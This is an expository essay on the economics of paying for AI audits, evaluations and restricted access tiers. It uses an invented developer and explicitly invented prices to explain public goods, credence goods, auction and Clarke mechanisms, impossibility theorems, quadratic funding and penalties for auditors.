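# Markets for AI Audits, Evaluations and Access Tiers

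## Audits, evaluations and access tiers as things that are bought and sold

There is now a small market for services related to the most capable AI models. Developers mostly buy evaluations and audits, and sell access tiers. An *evaluation* tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An *audit* is an outside party's assessment of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, often based partly on evaluations. An *access tier* is a level of access to a model. The developer decides who may use it, which capabilities and safeguards it includes, and what it costs.

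The meanings of "audit" and "evaluation" vary between papers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" broadly, to cover the study of a developer's organisation as well as its models, and they expect a proper audit to include secure access to the developer's non-public information. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for an examination of the technology alone and "assurance" for one that covers both technology and process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. So two firms that quote a price for "an audit" may be offering different services.

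### One release, three deals

Take an invented developer, Calder, which is about to release a model that can find weaknesses in software and write working code to exploit them. (Every price, valuation and probability in the examples below is invented too.)

Calder first pays a small testing firm $400,000 to evaluate its model. The testers measure how far the model gets on its own in breaking into a simulated company network, and how easily a user can get past its refusals by prompting. Calder's engineers can then fix the problems the testers find. The results also help a bank that is choosing between models, the insurer that writes the bank's cyber policy, a rival developer whose next model will have the same skills, and a government office concerned about power grids. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists similar uses for third-party evaluation: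 checking developers' claims, informing procurement and building public trust. If a bad test makes the model look less capable than it is, Calder releases it with weak safeguards, and most of the harm falls on people whose systems are broken into.

Calder also pays for the audit, which costs $1.5 million. An audit firm spends two months reading Calder's records, interviewing staff and checking whether Calder followed its published safety policy, for instance whether anyone with the power to stop the release read the test results. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) listed the audited companies, large firms in the industry and taxpayers as candidates to pay for audits, but did not choose among them. It also mentioned "regulatory markets", in which private bodies compete to carry out oversight toward goals that a government sets. As of December 2025, the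 money for outside assessors came from philanthropy and from the developers themselves, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

A good audit lets customers skip some of their own checking and gives Calder a result to show cautious buyers. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) points out that audit results usually become public, so a failure also damages a company's reputation, which gives it a reason to improve beforehand. If the audit is poorly done, customers rely on controls that don't exist, and careful rivals lose contracts to Calder. The harm can also spread to a whole industry, safer firms included, as Brundage and colleagues say happened after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

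Calder then sells the model in two tiers. Anyone can buy the general tier for $20 a month, in which the model refuses to write attack code. Security firms that pass an identity check can buy a restricted tier for $5,000 a month, with most of those refusals switched off, so that they can find holes in their clients' systems before criminals do. This benefits the security firms and everybody who runs the software they repair. If Calder lets in the wrong customer, or an honest customer loses a password, the victims are people outside the contract. They may also have had little warning, because outsiders usually test the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes in a footnote that such tests reveal little about a version with fewer guardrails that only certain customers can use.

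### What a price can carry

Prices allocate most goods, so nobody has to list who benefits and by how much. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used tin as an example. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A manufacturer doesn't need to know which of these happened, or where, because the higher price is enough reason to use less tin or switch to a substitute. The price of the substitute then changes too, and the effect spreads to other goods. Hayek was arguing against central planning. He thought that much of the knowledge that matters is about particular circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, and that no office could collect it in time to use it.

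A party's *valuation* of a good is the most it would pay for it. If a solder maker values a kilo of tin at $40 and a toy maker values one at $25, a price rise from $20 to $30 makes the toy maker stop buying while the solder maker continues, without either disclosing its valuation. An onlooker can infer only that the solder maker's valuation is at least $30 and the toy maker's is between $20 and $30, but those bounds are enough for allocating tin.

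Hayek did not claim that the adjustment is ever perfect, and he noted that it works less well as prices grow rigid. It also leans on conditions that tin meets fairly well. LIRNEasia's *What is mechanism design?* (2007), an introduction to that year's Nobel prize in economics, names the usual ways in which real markets miss them: competition is not completely free, consumers are not perfectly informed, and private dealings create costs and benefits for society. Turned round, these become three requirements. The buyer should bear the costs and enjoy the benefits of the purchase, should be able to judge quality, and should have a choice of sellers. A tin buyer uses the tin, can assay it, and can go to another smelter. (Pollution from the mine is another matter.)

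### Where the conditions fail

Published findings from an evaluation like Calder's are a *public good*, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. Suppose a more thorough test would cost $1 million and be worth $500,000 to Calder and $50,000 to each of thirty business customers. The test is worth buying because its total value is $2 million. But neither Calder nor any single customer will pay $1 million for it, because it is worth less than that to each of them, and each customer does best by waiting for the others to pay.

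Esposito and Zhang (2026) make the same point in *The Benchmark Ceiling* with a model of benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare AI systems. Let *I* be the money spent on keeping a benchmark valid, *B* the validity it produces, *V(B)* the value of that validity to everyone, and *C(I)* the cost. A planner acting for everyone would maximise *V(B)* − *C(I)*. A private producer captures only a fraction α of the value, so it maximises α*V(B)* − *C(I)* and spends less. If the value were 2√*I* and the cost simply *I*, the planner would spend 1 and the producer α², so a producer that captured 30% of the value would spend 9% of the right amount. The size of the shortfall depends on the curves, which are invented here, but the producer spends too little whenever α is below one.

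A developer can raise its α by keeping the finding private or showing it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. But the developer then chooses which findings others see, and Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Developers can also have narrow reasons for testing at all. One interviewee in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

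Evaluators are also scarce, partly because developers can restrict who tests their models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stresses that an outside evaluator needs both access to the model and the developer's permission to test it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews literature showing that researchers who test a model without permission risk losing their access or receiving legal threats. If the bank distrusts the tester Calder chose, it therefore can't simply commission another of equal standing.

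Judging quality is the main difficulty with the audit. Economists use the term *credence good* for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Car repair is a familiar example, since a customer whose car now runs may not know whether it needed the new part. An audit is even harder to judge, because a sound audit and a careless one can both produce a clean report followed by a year without a serious incident. Suppose a customer starts out thinking it equally likely that Calder's audit was sound or careless, and that the chance of a serious incident within a year is 1% after a sound audit and 5% after a careless one. If the year passes without an incident, the customer should lower the chance that the audit was careless only from 50% to 49%. An incident would raise it to 83%, but too late for the information to be much use.

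The usual remedy for credence goods is a certificate from an independent third party, which consumers tend to trust more than the producer's own claims, according to *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026). An audit is already such a certificate, so applying this remedy to audits would require someone else to certify the auditor.

Having a choice of sellers doesn't obviously help either. Competition pushes sellers to please whoever pays. Under a *developer-pays* arrangement, the developer under assessment chooses and pays its assessor, so sellers would compete to please Calder, which would generally prefer a clean report. More audit firms could mean more chances to find a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

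Access tiers come closest to ordinary commerce. A security firm can try the restricted tier for a month, see whether it finds more bugs, and may be able to buy something similar from another developer. But the price doesn't account for *externalities*, the harms or benefits to people outside the transaction. Suppose Calder charges $5,000 a month for a tier that the firm values at $8,000 and that costs $1,000 to serve, so together they gain $7,000. If each month there is a one in a thousand chance that the access leaks to a criminal who does $10 million of damage, other people bear an expected loss of $10,000, and the sale does more harm than good. But the firm's repairs might also save other people $20,000 a month. The sale would then do much more good than harm, and $5,000 would be too high a price because it shuts out smaller firms whose work would be worth having. Since the price is $5,000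 in both cases, it can't be used to tell them apart.

### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Not being able to judge quality does damage in two ways, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the other.

*Adverse selection* concerns what a seller or insurance applicant already knows before the deal. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed it in the used-car market. Owners know whether their car is a lemon and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality on sale and then the price again. In his numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p* (up to 2), only cars of quality below *p* are for sale. Their average quality is *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer,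 so nobody pays *p*. No car sells at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

Brundage and colleagues see the same danger among AI developers. Responsible developers bear the cost of their safety work, while less cautious ones can make similar claims more cheaply. They hope audits will make the difference visible. Akerlof did expect private institutions to emerge to fill such gaps, though he also expected them to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own". But his argument applies to auditors too. If customers can't tell a diligent audit firm from a careless one, both earn the same fee and the diligent one has higher costs. The problem is harder for audits than for used cars, because a car's owner eventually learns how good it is, whereas Calder's customers may never learn how good the audit was.

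*Moral hazard* concerns what one party does after a deal is made, when the other cannot see it. In the textbook example, which Social Science Space takes from the work of the economist Bengt Holmström, an employer cannot watch an employee's effort and can pay only on the outcome. Calder's audit firm might be competent but sign up for two months' work and do only two weeks of it. Exams and licences for auditors would help against adverse selection but do little about moral hazard. The usual remedy is payment by results, which is hard to apply to audits because their visible result is a favourable or an unfavourable report, and a bonus for either kind will tend to produce more of that kind.

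### Not knowing the worth, and not knowing the work

People often confuse not knowing what a good is worth to those who would benefit from it with not knowing whether the seller delivered it. Both facts can be *non-verifiable*, meaning that one party knows them but can't prove them to others, so no contract or court can make a payment depend on them directly. For example, the bank knows roughly how much a thorough evaluation of Calder's model would save it, and the testing firm knows whether it tried two thousand attacks or two hundred.

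Economists approach both gaps by designing a *mechanism*, a set of rules that turns what participants report or bid into an allocation and payments. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award traces the idea to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome. In 1972 he added incentive compatibility. A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if reporting truthfully serves each participant's own interest. Asking the thirty customers what the thorough test is worth to them and charging each the sum it names is not incentive-compatible, because the bank will name zero and hope that the others don't. For a single ordinary object, a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid is incentive-compatible. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what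 it pays, so it may as well bid its true valuation.

Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. Perfect rules for eliciting valuations might show that the customers would together pay $1.5 million for an honest test, but the money could still go to a lazy tester, and even perfect supervision of the tester wouldn't show whether the test was worth buying. A valuation exists only in the bank's own plans, so about all anyone can do is arrange the payments so that the bank gains nothing by lying. Diligence can sometimes be checked, at a cost, because it leaves traces such as logs, hours worked or a flaw that a second team finds later.

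The two gaps are also hard to tell apart. Suppose the bank would pay $50,000 for an honest test and nothing for a careless one, and thinks the two are equally likely. It will offer $25,000. A second bank fully trusts the testers but has less exposure to the model, and it also offers $25,000. Convincing proof of the testers' diligence would double the first offer but not change the second, and someone who sees only the offers can't tell which bank is which.

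## Theory: finding out what an evaluation is worth to those who benefit

We assume for now that testers are honest and that everybody knows it. A test's value to the people who would use it is still unknown. This does no harm in one case, when a seller has a single thing to offer and whoever buys it keeps the whole benefit.

Say a testing firm has two free weeks in March, and three developers each want a private examination of their next model. Calder would pay up to $300,000, a second developer up to $220,000 and a small non-profit lab up to $90,000. (The sums here and in later examples are again invented.) The firm sells the two weeks in a sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid the most they would pay, Calder wins and pays $220,000, which is $80,000 less than the examination is worth to it.

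Calder can't do better than bidding $300,000. A bid of $250,000 or $400,000 would also win, at the same price. A bid of $200,000 would lose, and Calder would miss a slot it could have had for $80,000 less than the slot is worth to it. The second developer could win only by bidding above $300,000, and would then pay $300,000 for something worth $220,000 to it. The same reasoning works whatever the other bids are, so no bidder has to guess them.

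Vickrey (1961) made this argument in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, and valued the second-price rule for the effort it saves bidders. When winners pay their own bids, each bidder bids less than its valuation and has to estimate its rivals' valuations to decide how much less. In Vickrey's simplest case, with *N* bidders whose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of its valuation, so three bidders would each bid two-thirds. The average price in that case is the same whether the winner pays its own bid or the second-highest bid. But when the bidders differ in ways they know about and winners pay their own bids, the item can go to a bidder who doesn't value it most.

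Vickrey assumed that bidders don't collude. If Calder pays the second developer not to bid, the price drops to $90,000. He also worried about a corrupt selling agent, who could join the winner in paying the runner-up to keep quiet and then set the price at the third-highest bid.

Even when everyone bids honestly, the testing firm learns from the $220,000 price only what the runner-up would have paid, and nothing about how much the test would benefit people outside the auction. If the non-profit gives its model away and thousands of small businesses run it, a test of that model might spare them $2 million in break-ins, while a test of Calder's might spare outsiders $100,000. The two weeks would then do far more good at the non-profit, but Calder would still win them. The non-profit's bid is also limited by how much money it has. A lab with only $90,000 can't bid more than that, however badly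 it needs the test. When economists call the second-price auction efficient, they mean only that the item goes to the bidder who would pay the most for it.

### When everyone can use the findings

Amounts from here on are in thousands of dollars. Suppose a test costs 90 and its findings go to everyone. It is worth 20 to the developer, 70 to a customer and 30 to an insurer. The total, 120, is more than the test costs, so the three should buy it together, though none of them would buy it alone.

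If the three split the cost in proportion to what each says the test is worth, each can lower its own bill by understating that value. If all three answer honestly, the customer pays 52.5. If the customer says 45 instead of 70, the stated values total 95, which still covers the cost, and the customer pays about 42.6. But if the developer and the insurer also understate, saying 10 and 20, the total falls to 75 and the three don't buy the test. Economists call this attempt to leave the bill to others *free riding*. *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) shows that taxes tied to people's stated benefits lead them to understate those benefits and the group to buy too little, and then proposes a solution.

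Clarke's scheme is a method for deciding how much of a public good to buy. For a yes-or-no purchase, a court or government fixes each party's share of the cost before anyone reports a valuation. Suppose there are three parties with shares of 30 each. They then report their valuations, and the group buys if the reports add up to at least 90. Finally, the organiser checks for each party whether the others' gains and losses, after paying their shares, would have led to the opposite decision. A party that changes the decision is *pivotal* and pays an extra sum equal to the net loss its report causes the others.

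| | Value | Share of cost | Value minus share | Same for the other two | Extra payment | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | 30 | −10 | +40 | 0 | −10 |
| Customer | 70 | 30 | +40 | −10 | 10 | +30 |
| Insurer | 30 | 30 | 0 | +30 | 0 | 0 |

Here the group buys the test, and only the customer is pivotal. Without the customer, the other two would turn it down, because they would together lose 10 from the purchase. The customer therefore pays a further 10.

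The customer gains nothing by misreporting, because its report affects only whether the purchase goes through. The others have reported 50 between them, so the purchase goes through if the customer reports at least 40, and the customer then pays 40 in all (30 plus 10). It can't change that amount, just as a winning bidder in Vickrey's auction can't change its own price. The test is worth 70 to the customer, so it wants the purchase, and an honest report of 70 secures it. If the test were worth only 35, the customer would prefer to go without, and an honest report of 35 would stop the purchase.

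The developer loses 10, since it pays 30 for a test worth 20 to it. Reporting zero wouldn't help, because the reported values would still total 100, more than the cost of 90. To block the purchase, it would have to claim that the test would harm it by more than 10. It would then be pivotal and owe 40, the net gain that the other two would lose.

### The surplus, the refusals and the side deals

The three parties have paid 100 for a test that costs 90, and the extra 10 can't be returned to them without encouraging false reports. Suppose it is split equally, so that each gets 3.3. The insurer then does better by reporting a value of 5 instead of 30. The reported total is 95, so the group still buys the test. The customer's extra payment rises to 35, because the other two now appear to lose 35, and the insurer's third of the refund rises to 11.7. But if the developer also underreports, giving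 a value of zero, the total falls to 75 and nobody gets a test. The surplus therefore has to go to someone whose report didn't help determine it, or to nobody.

Clarke knew that contributions would equal or exceed the cost. In a footnote he suggested estimating the excess and rebating it as a fixed sum before anyone reports. He also thought the excess would usually be tiny. Under simplifying assumptions about demand, he put it at (*D*²/2)/(*n* − 1) of the cost, where *n* is the number of participants and *D* is the proportional gap between a party's assigned price and the price implied by the others' reports. With eleven participants and a gap of 10%, the excess is 0.05% of the cost. In the example it is 11% of the cost. Clarke's result relies on there being many participants, so it offers little reassurance about a market with three interested parties.

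Participation is a bigger problem. The developer loses 10, so it will leave if it can. The remaining two still value the test at 100 between them, but their shares rise to 45 each. The insurer would then pay 45 for something worth 30 to it, so it leaves too. The customer values the test at 70 and won't pay the full 90 alone. The scheme therefore needs either somebody with the power to make people take part or better cost shares. If the developer paid 15, the customer 52.5 and the insurer 22.5, everyone would gain, and nobody would be pivotal, so there would be no surplus. But those shares are proportional to the valuations, so whoever set them would already have to know the valuations and wouldn't need the mechanism.

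Collusion is another problem. Suppose two customers value a different test at 35 each and a developer values it at zero. The total is 70 and the cost is 90, so the group shouldn't buy. If each customer claims 200, neither is pivotal, because the other's claim is enough to justify the purchase. Each customer pays 30, gains 5 and owes nothing extra, while the developer pays 30 for a test it doesn't value. Clarke argued that side deals would leave the amount bought at its best level, but he was considering deals to reduce excess payments, whereas this one makes the group buy when it shouldn't. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, describe the family of mechanisms that includes Clarke's as fragile to collusion and risky for participants. They cite one laboratory success and a judgment that such mechanisms are generally impractical.

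### Three impossibility theorems

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the late 1970s that no cleverer rule avoids the surplus. Their theorem concerns a group choosing among public projects. Each member's benefit can be expressed in money and added to whatever money the member has (economists call this quasi-linear utility), and a member may have any valuation at all. They proved that only mechanisms in one family, named after the economist Theodore Groves, always choose the project with the highest total value and make honesty each member's best policy whatever the others report. In that family, each member's final gain equals the group's total gain minus an amount that depends only on the other members' reports. Green and Laffont also proved that no mechanism in the family makes payments match the cost exactly for every possible set of valuations.

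A case with two parties shows why. After paying its share of the cost, each party either gains 10 or loses 10 from a test. The group's total gain *S* is 20 if both gain, and zero otherwise, because the group then has no reason to buy. Under a Groves mechanism the first party ends up with *S* − *h*₁, where *h*₁ depends only on the second party's valuation, and the second ends up with *S* − *h*₂, where *h*₂ depends only on the first's. If no money leaves the group, these amounts must add up to *S*, so *S* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ in all four cases. The values of *S* when both gain and when both lose add up to 20, while those in the two mixed cases add up to zero. But each pair of cases includes every value of *h*₁ and *h*₂ exactly once, so the two sums would have to be equal.

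The result depends on how strict the honesty requirement is. If honesty only has to be each member's best policy on average, and members have independent valuations and correct beliefs about each other, some mechanisms do balance the budget. They still can't guarantee that everyone will want to take part.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) showed how much trouble voluntary participation causes even in a private sale between two parties. Their seller has one indivisible item and their buyer may want it. Each knows only its own valuation. The two valuations are independent draws from continuous distributions that both sides know, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so that a trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Both sides care only about expected money. The theorem rules out any mechanism with all of these properties:

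- the item changes hands exactly when it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller;
- honesty is each side's best policy on average;
- each side, knowing its own valuation, is willing to take part;
- no outsider puts in money.

A bank might value a private test at 60 when the work costs the testing firm 40. A Groves rule keeps both sides honest by charging the bank the cost that the firm reports, 40, and paying the firm the value that the bank reports, 60. An outsider has to cover the missing 20, which is the entire gain from the trade. Without an outsider, the bank understates its value and the firm overstates its cost. If each figure was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best unsubsidised rule lets a deal go ahead only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, so this one would fall through. The theorem requires the ranges of possible values and costs to overlap.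 If everyone had known that the cost was below 50 and the value above it, a fixed price of 50 would have worked every time.

Two decades earlier, Vickrey had found the same deficit in his design for a public agency that bought from all sellers and sold to all buyers on terms that rewarded honest reports. The agency would pay out more than it took in. Every change he tried that reduced the loss either required outside knowledge of the right price or gave people a reason to misreport again. He doubted that anyone could justify running the agency in full.

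All of this assumes that each party knows what the test is worth to it, regardless of what the others know. That assumption fits evaluations poorly, because much of what the parties know is about the model's dangers. Suppose two banks would each save 50 from a test of Calder's model. The first has also seen the model leak passwords during a trial, which makes a test worth another 100 to other customers. The second has seen nothing. Both banks have the same preferences over tests and payments, so any reward that would lead the first to report the leak would also lead the second to invent one.

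Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu (2001) turned this into a theorem. They assume that each party's information has several dimensions, is independent of the other parties' information, and affects their valuations as well as its own. Under these assumptions, except in coincidental cases, no mechanism can both make honesty each party's best strategy on average and always choose the best outcome, even with compulsory participation and unlimited subsidies. If each party's information is a single number that matters more to its own valuation than to anyone else's, efficient mechanisms can still exist. Of the three results, this one seems the most damaging for evaluations, since money and compulsion can overcome the other two.

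### Quadratic funding

Buterin and colleagues accept the need for outside money and ask how best to spend it. Under *quadratic funding*, anyone can contribute to any project, and a sponsor tops up the contributions by a formula. If the contributions to a project are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, the project receives

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

A project receives 100, with no subsidy, if one person contributes 100, but it receives 10,000 if a hundred people contribute 1 each. Small contributions receive the largest match because they come from people who each enjoy a small part of the benefit, and free riding is worst among these people.

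Suppose the three parties from the earlier example now choose how much testing to buy, and *F* dollars of testing is worth 4√*F* to the developer, 14√*F* to the customer and 6√*F* to the insurer. Total value minus cost is highest at *F* = $144. With ordinary donations, the customer would spend $49, the point at which another dollar of testing is worth a dollar to it, and the others would give nothing. Under quadratic funding, the developer gives $4, the customer $49 and the insurer $9. The square roots of these contributions add up to 2 + 7 + 3 = 12, so the project receives 12² = $144, of which the sponsor pays $82.

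The level of funding comes out right because of how much testing an extra dollar adds. An extra dollar from the developer adds six dollars of testing (12 divided by 2). At that level of funding, the developer values another dollar of testing at one-sixth of a dollar, so it has no reason to give more or less. The customer values another dollar of testing at seven-twelfths of a dollar and the insurer at three-twelfths. The three values add up to exactly one dollar, which is the condition for the best level of funding. Buterin and colleagues prove that this condition is met for any smooth valuations in which each further dollar is worth less than the last.

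Nobody has to take part, and contributors never do worse than with a plain donation. The sponsor bears the cost. If contributors have to cover the subsidy through taxes and take this into account, projects get too little funding. In a large population that can also contribute against projects, Buterin and colleagues find that funding may stop when another dollar would still be worth about two dollars to everyone combined. They propose that sponsors with limited budgets pay only a fraction α of the full formula and leave the remaining 1 − α as plain donations. With α at a quarter, funding for a widely supported project stops growing when another dollar would still be worth about four. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines how much efficiency is lost under such limits.

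The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has used quadratic funding for open-source software and other public goods. According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), each round has a fixed subsidy pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000, from software foundations, NGOs and companies, and staff vet projects by hand to decide which ones people can fund.

Collusion is even more profitable here than under Clarke's scheme. If a testing firm gives 100 to its own project, the project receives 100. If the firm instead gives 1 to each of a hundred friends, who then contribute it, the project receives 10,000. The proof assumes that the sponsor can tell participants apart and that they act separately. Buterin and colleagues concede that the scheme may be open to collusion and examine variations that might protect it. For AI evaluations, the contributors would mostly be companies, which can contribute through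 subsidiaries. A tester could also quietly refund its clients' contributions by discounting other work.

### Levies, and measuring value instead of asking

Under a compulsory levy, companies don't have to report what a test is worth to them. The government charges every developer, or every large customer, based on something observable, such as revenue, and spends the proceeds on tests. This is one way to provide *pooled funding*, in which assessors draw on a common fund and no developer pays its own assessor directly. A company can't free ride on a levy or gain by lying about a test's value. It can still understate its revenue, but auditors and tax offices have long experience with that.

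The levy doesn't settle which tests to buy. The payers could vote, but a vote ignores how much each voter cares. If a test costs 90, split equally among three payers who value it at 20, 25 and 75, two of them will vote against it even though it is worth 120 in total. If they value it at 35, 35 and 5, two will vote for it even though it is worth only 75. Buterin and colleagues explain that majority voting follows the median valuation, whereas the right decision depends on the mean. They expect it to do worst for small communities and for new projects whose value few people understand yet, such as a test for a newly discovered danger. Charging payers in proportion to their benefit would make them agree, but Buterin and colleagues point out that this leaves open how anyone would know the benefit.

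The usual alternative is to have an official decide. Clarke expected something like this to happen within his own scheme. He thought most people would let the government estimate their demand from things it can observe, such as income, and pay the resulting charge, because working out an exact valuation takes effort and seldom changes the result. Only groups with unusual needs, he thought, would report their own valuations. The official's estimate may be poor, and much of the evidence will come from testers who want contracts and developers who don't want tests. But an official can try to count the people whose systems a criminal might break into. They aren't among the three parties in the table above, and no mechanism adds up the valuations of people who never report. When most of the benefit goes to these people, an official's rough guess could easily be closer to the evaluation's full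 value than an exact total that leaves them out.

The official might try to measure a test's value and pay that amount. Researchers have tried something similar with training data, where they can measure how much each supplier's data improves a model. The *leave-one-out* method values a supplier by how much performance drops without it. The *Shapley value* averages a supplier's contribution over all the groups it might have joined. Suppose two testing firms each find the same flaw, worth 100 to fix. Leave-one-out gives both firms zero, because if either is removed, the other still finds the flaw. The Shapley value gives each 50, because each has an even chance of being added first and contributing the full 100.

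*Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025; originally titled *From Fairness to Truthfulness*) examines what happens when such scores are used as prices. In its market, the buyers' benefits are known, but only the sellers know what it costs them to share data. A platform asks sellers for their costs, then decides how much data to take from each. Under both leave-one-out and the Shapley value, sellers can gain by misreporting their costs. In a simulated market with one buyer and three sellers, a seller whose true cost factor was 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under the Shapley value. The resulting inefficiency was small, at 2% for leave-one-out and 8% for the Shapley value by the paper's own ratios, though the formula printed for leave-one-out uses a report of 6, not 9.

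Under leave-one-out, a seller gains by overstating its cost. The platform responds by taking less data from that seller and possibly more from the others. The others' extra data helps maintain the model's performance, on which the first seller's payment depends, so the payment falls by less than the seller saves. A Groves-type payment removes the incentive to lie by subtracting the other sellers' costs. Fan and colleagues also identify the smallest payment that keeps sellers honest without leaving any of them worse off. They get an impossibility result close to Myerson and Satterthwaite's when buyers' benefits are private as well, with losses that can be arbitrarily large in the worst case.

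*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) tested leave-one-out and two versions of the Shapley value with 12 common ways of filling in missing data, and found the valuation scores unstable. A buyer who controls such choices could push prices down. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless builds a market on valuation scores, and compares scoring methods by how well the purchased data trains the buyers' models. That is a sensible way to choose what to buy, but a score that picks good data can still reward a seller for misstating its cost.

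Exact scores also take a lot of computation, because someone has to retrain the model without each supplier's data. *A Theory of Data Acquisition and Pricing at Scale* calls the repeated retraining infeasible in practice. A data buyer at least has a model it could retrain, but an official scoring a testing firm the same way would need to know how many break-ins would have happened if that firm had never looked at Calder's model and everyone else had carried on without it.

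## Theory: paying for findings whose quality cannot be checked

Even when Calder's customers have agreed on what an audit is worth and have paid for it, the audit firm can still skimp on the work. It can also do all of the work and then leave out whatever Calder wouldn't like to read. (Sums and probabilities in the examples are invented, as before.)

### Why some experts stay honest

*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, sorts goods by when a buyer learns their quality. Buyers already know the quality of petrol, can judge clothes by inspecting them before buying, and learn the quality of wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods to the list, with repairs as a typical example.

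*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses a simple model to show that such markets can still work. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one and doesn't know which. An expert finds out, then supplies either a cheap treatment, which fixes only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which fixes both. The expert can cheat by supplying too little treatment, supplying too much, or billing for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one.

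Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that experts will be honest, at no extra cost to anyone, under three conditions. Customers must be alike, and each must stay with the expert who made the diagnosis. The third condition is that either customers can prove which treatment they received (verifiability) or the expert cannot get away with supplying too little (liability).

Verifiability works through prices. Suppose some developers need only a records check, which costs an audit firm $200,000, and others need a full investigation, which costs it $1 million. A firm that charges $300,000 and $1.4 million earns four times as much on an investigation, so it will tell every developer that it needs one. A firm that charges $400,000 and $1.2 million earns $200,000 either way, so it has no reason to misreport what a developer needs. Customers can work this out from the price list, so they choose firms with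 equal margins. Under liability alone, firms end up charging a single price for whatever the customer needs. They then have no reason to do too much, and the law stops them from doing too little.

If neither condition holds, every expert supplies the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. Customers expect this, so they pay no more than the cheap treatment is worth on average. Suppose a sufficient audit is worth $1.5 million and an insufficient one is worth nothing. If half of all developers need the full investigation, a records check is worth $750,000 on average, so firms still sell records checks, half of which are useless. If nine in ten developers need the full investigation, a records check is worth only $150,000, which is less than it costs. Nobody buys an audit in that case, although a full one would be worth $500,000 more than its cost.

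There is some evidence that experts take advantage of customers who know less. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, report that 50 of 180 Swiss dentists recommended dental work to a test patient who needed none.

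Audits meet neither condition well. Customers can't easily prove how hard the audit firm looked, and a court may struggle to hold it liable for an incident three years later. The 2006 model also assumes that experts don't skimp on the diagnosis, but the diagnosis is the whole service in an audit. *Experts vs. Discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2007) covers unseen effort, along with rivals who can't diagnose but can sell to customers who got their advice elsewhere. Published audits create a similar risk because a second firm could copy the conclusions and sell them for less.

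A larger difference is that a driver wants the car fixed, while Calder may welcome an audit that misses problems. If the audit firm earns the same margin on a shallow audit as on a deep one, it is indifferent between them, and the hope of being hired again can be enough to make it choose the shallow one.

### How large a penalty has to be

Let *G* be what the firm gains by going easy on Calder, *p* the chance that someone later proves it did, and *F* the penalty. Leniency brings in *G* for certain and costs *pF* on average. A firm that cares only about its average profit will therefore stay honest if

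*pF* ≥ *G*, or equivalently *F* ≥ *G*/*p*.

Suppose the saved work and Calder's future business are together worth $2 million. Suppose also that a serious incident follows one lenient audit in ten, and that investigators trace half of those incidents back to the auditor, so *p* is 5%. The penalty then has to be at least $40 million, for an audit that cost $1.5 million.

A small audit firm may own only $5 million. It can't lose more than that, whatever the legal penalty, so leniency costs it at most $250,000 on average. The chance of detection would have to be 40% to keep the firm honest.

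Investigators also make mistakes. If they wrongly blame a diligent firm 1% of the time, diligence lowers the chance of a penalty by only four percentage points, and the penalty has to rise to $50 million. Every diligent audit then carries an expected penalty of $500,000, which the firm will add to its fee or avoid by leaving the business.

*Liability* lets courts impose the penalty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain why liability is hard to apply even to repairs. A bad repair may hold for a while, so the liability has to last. But the later a breakdown happens, the more likely something else caused it. A customer who expects full compensation also has less reason to take care. If Calder's auditor had to reimburse it for every break-in, Calder might spend less on preventing them. Liability insurance would let a small firm cover a $40 million claim, but the insurer would then have to monitor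 the auditor.

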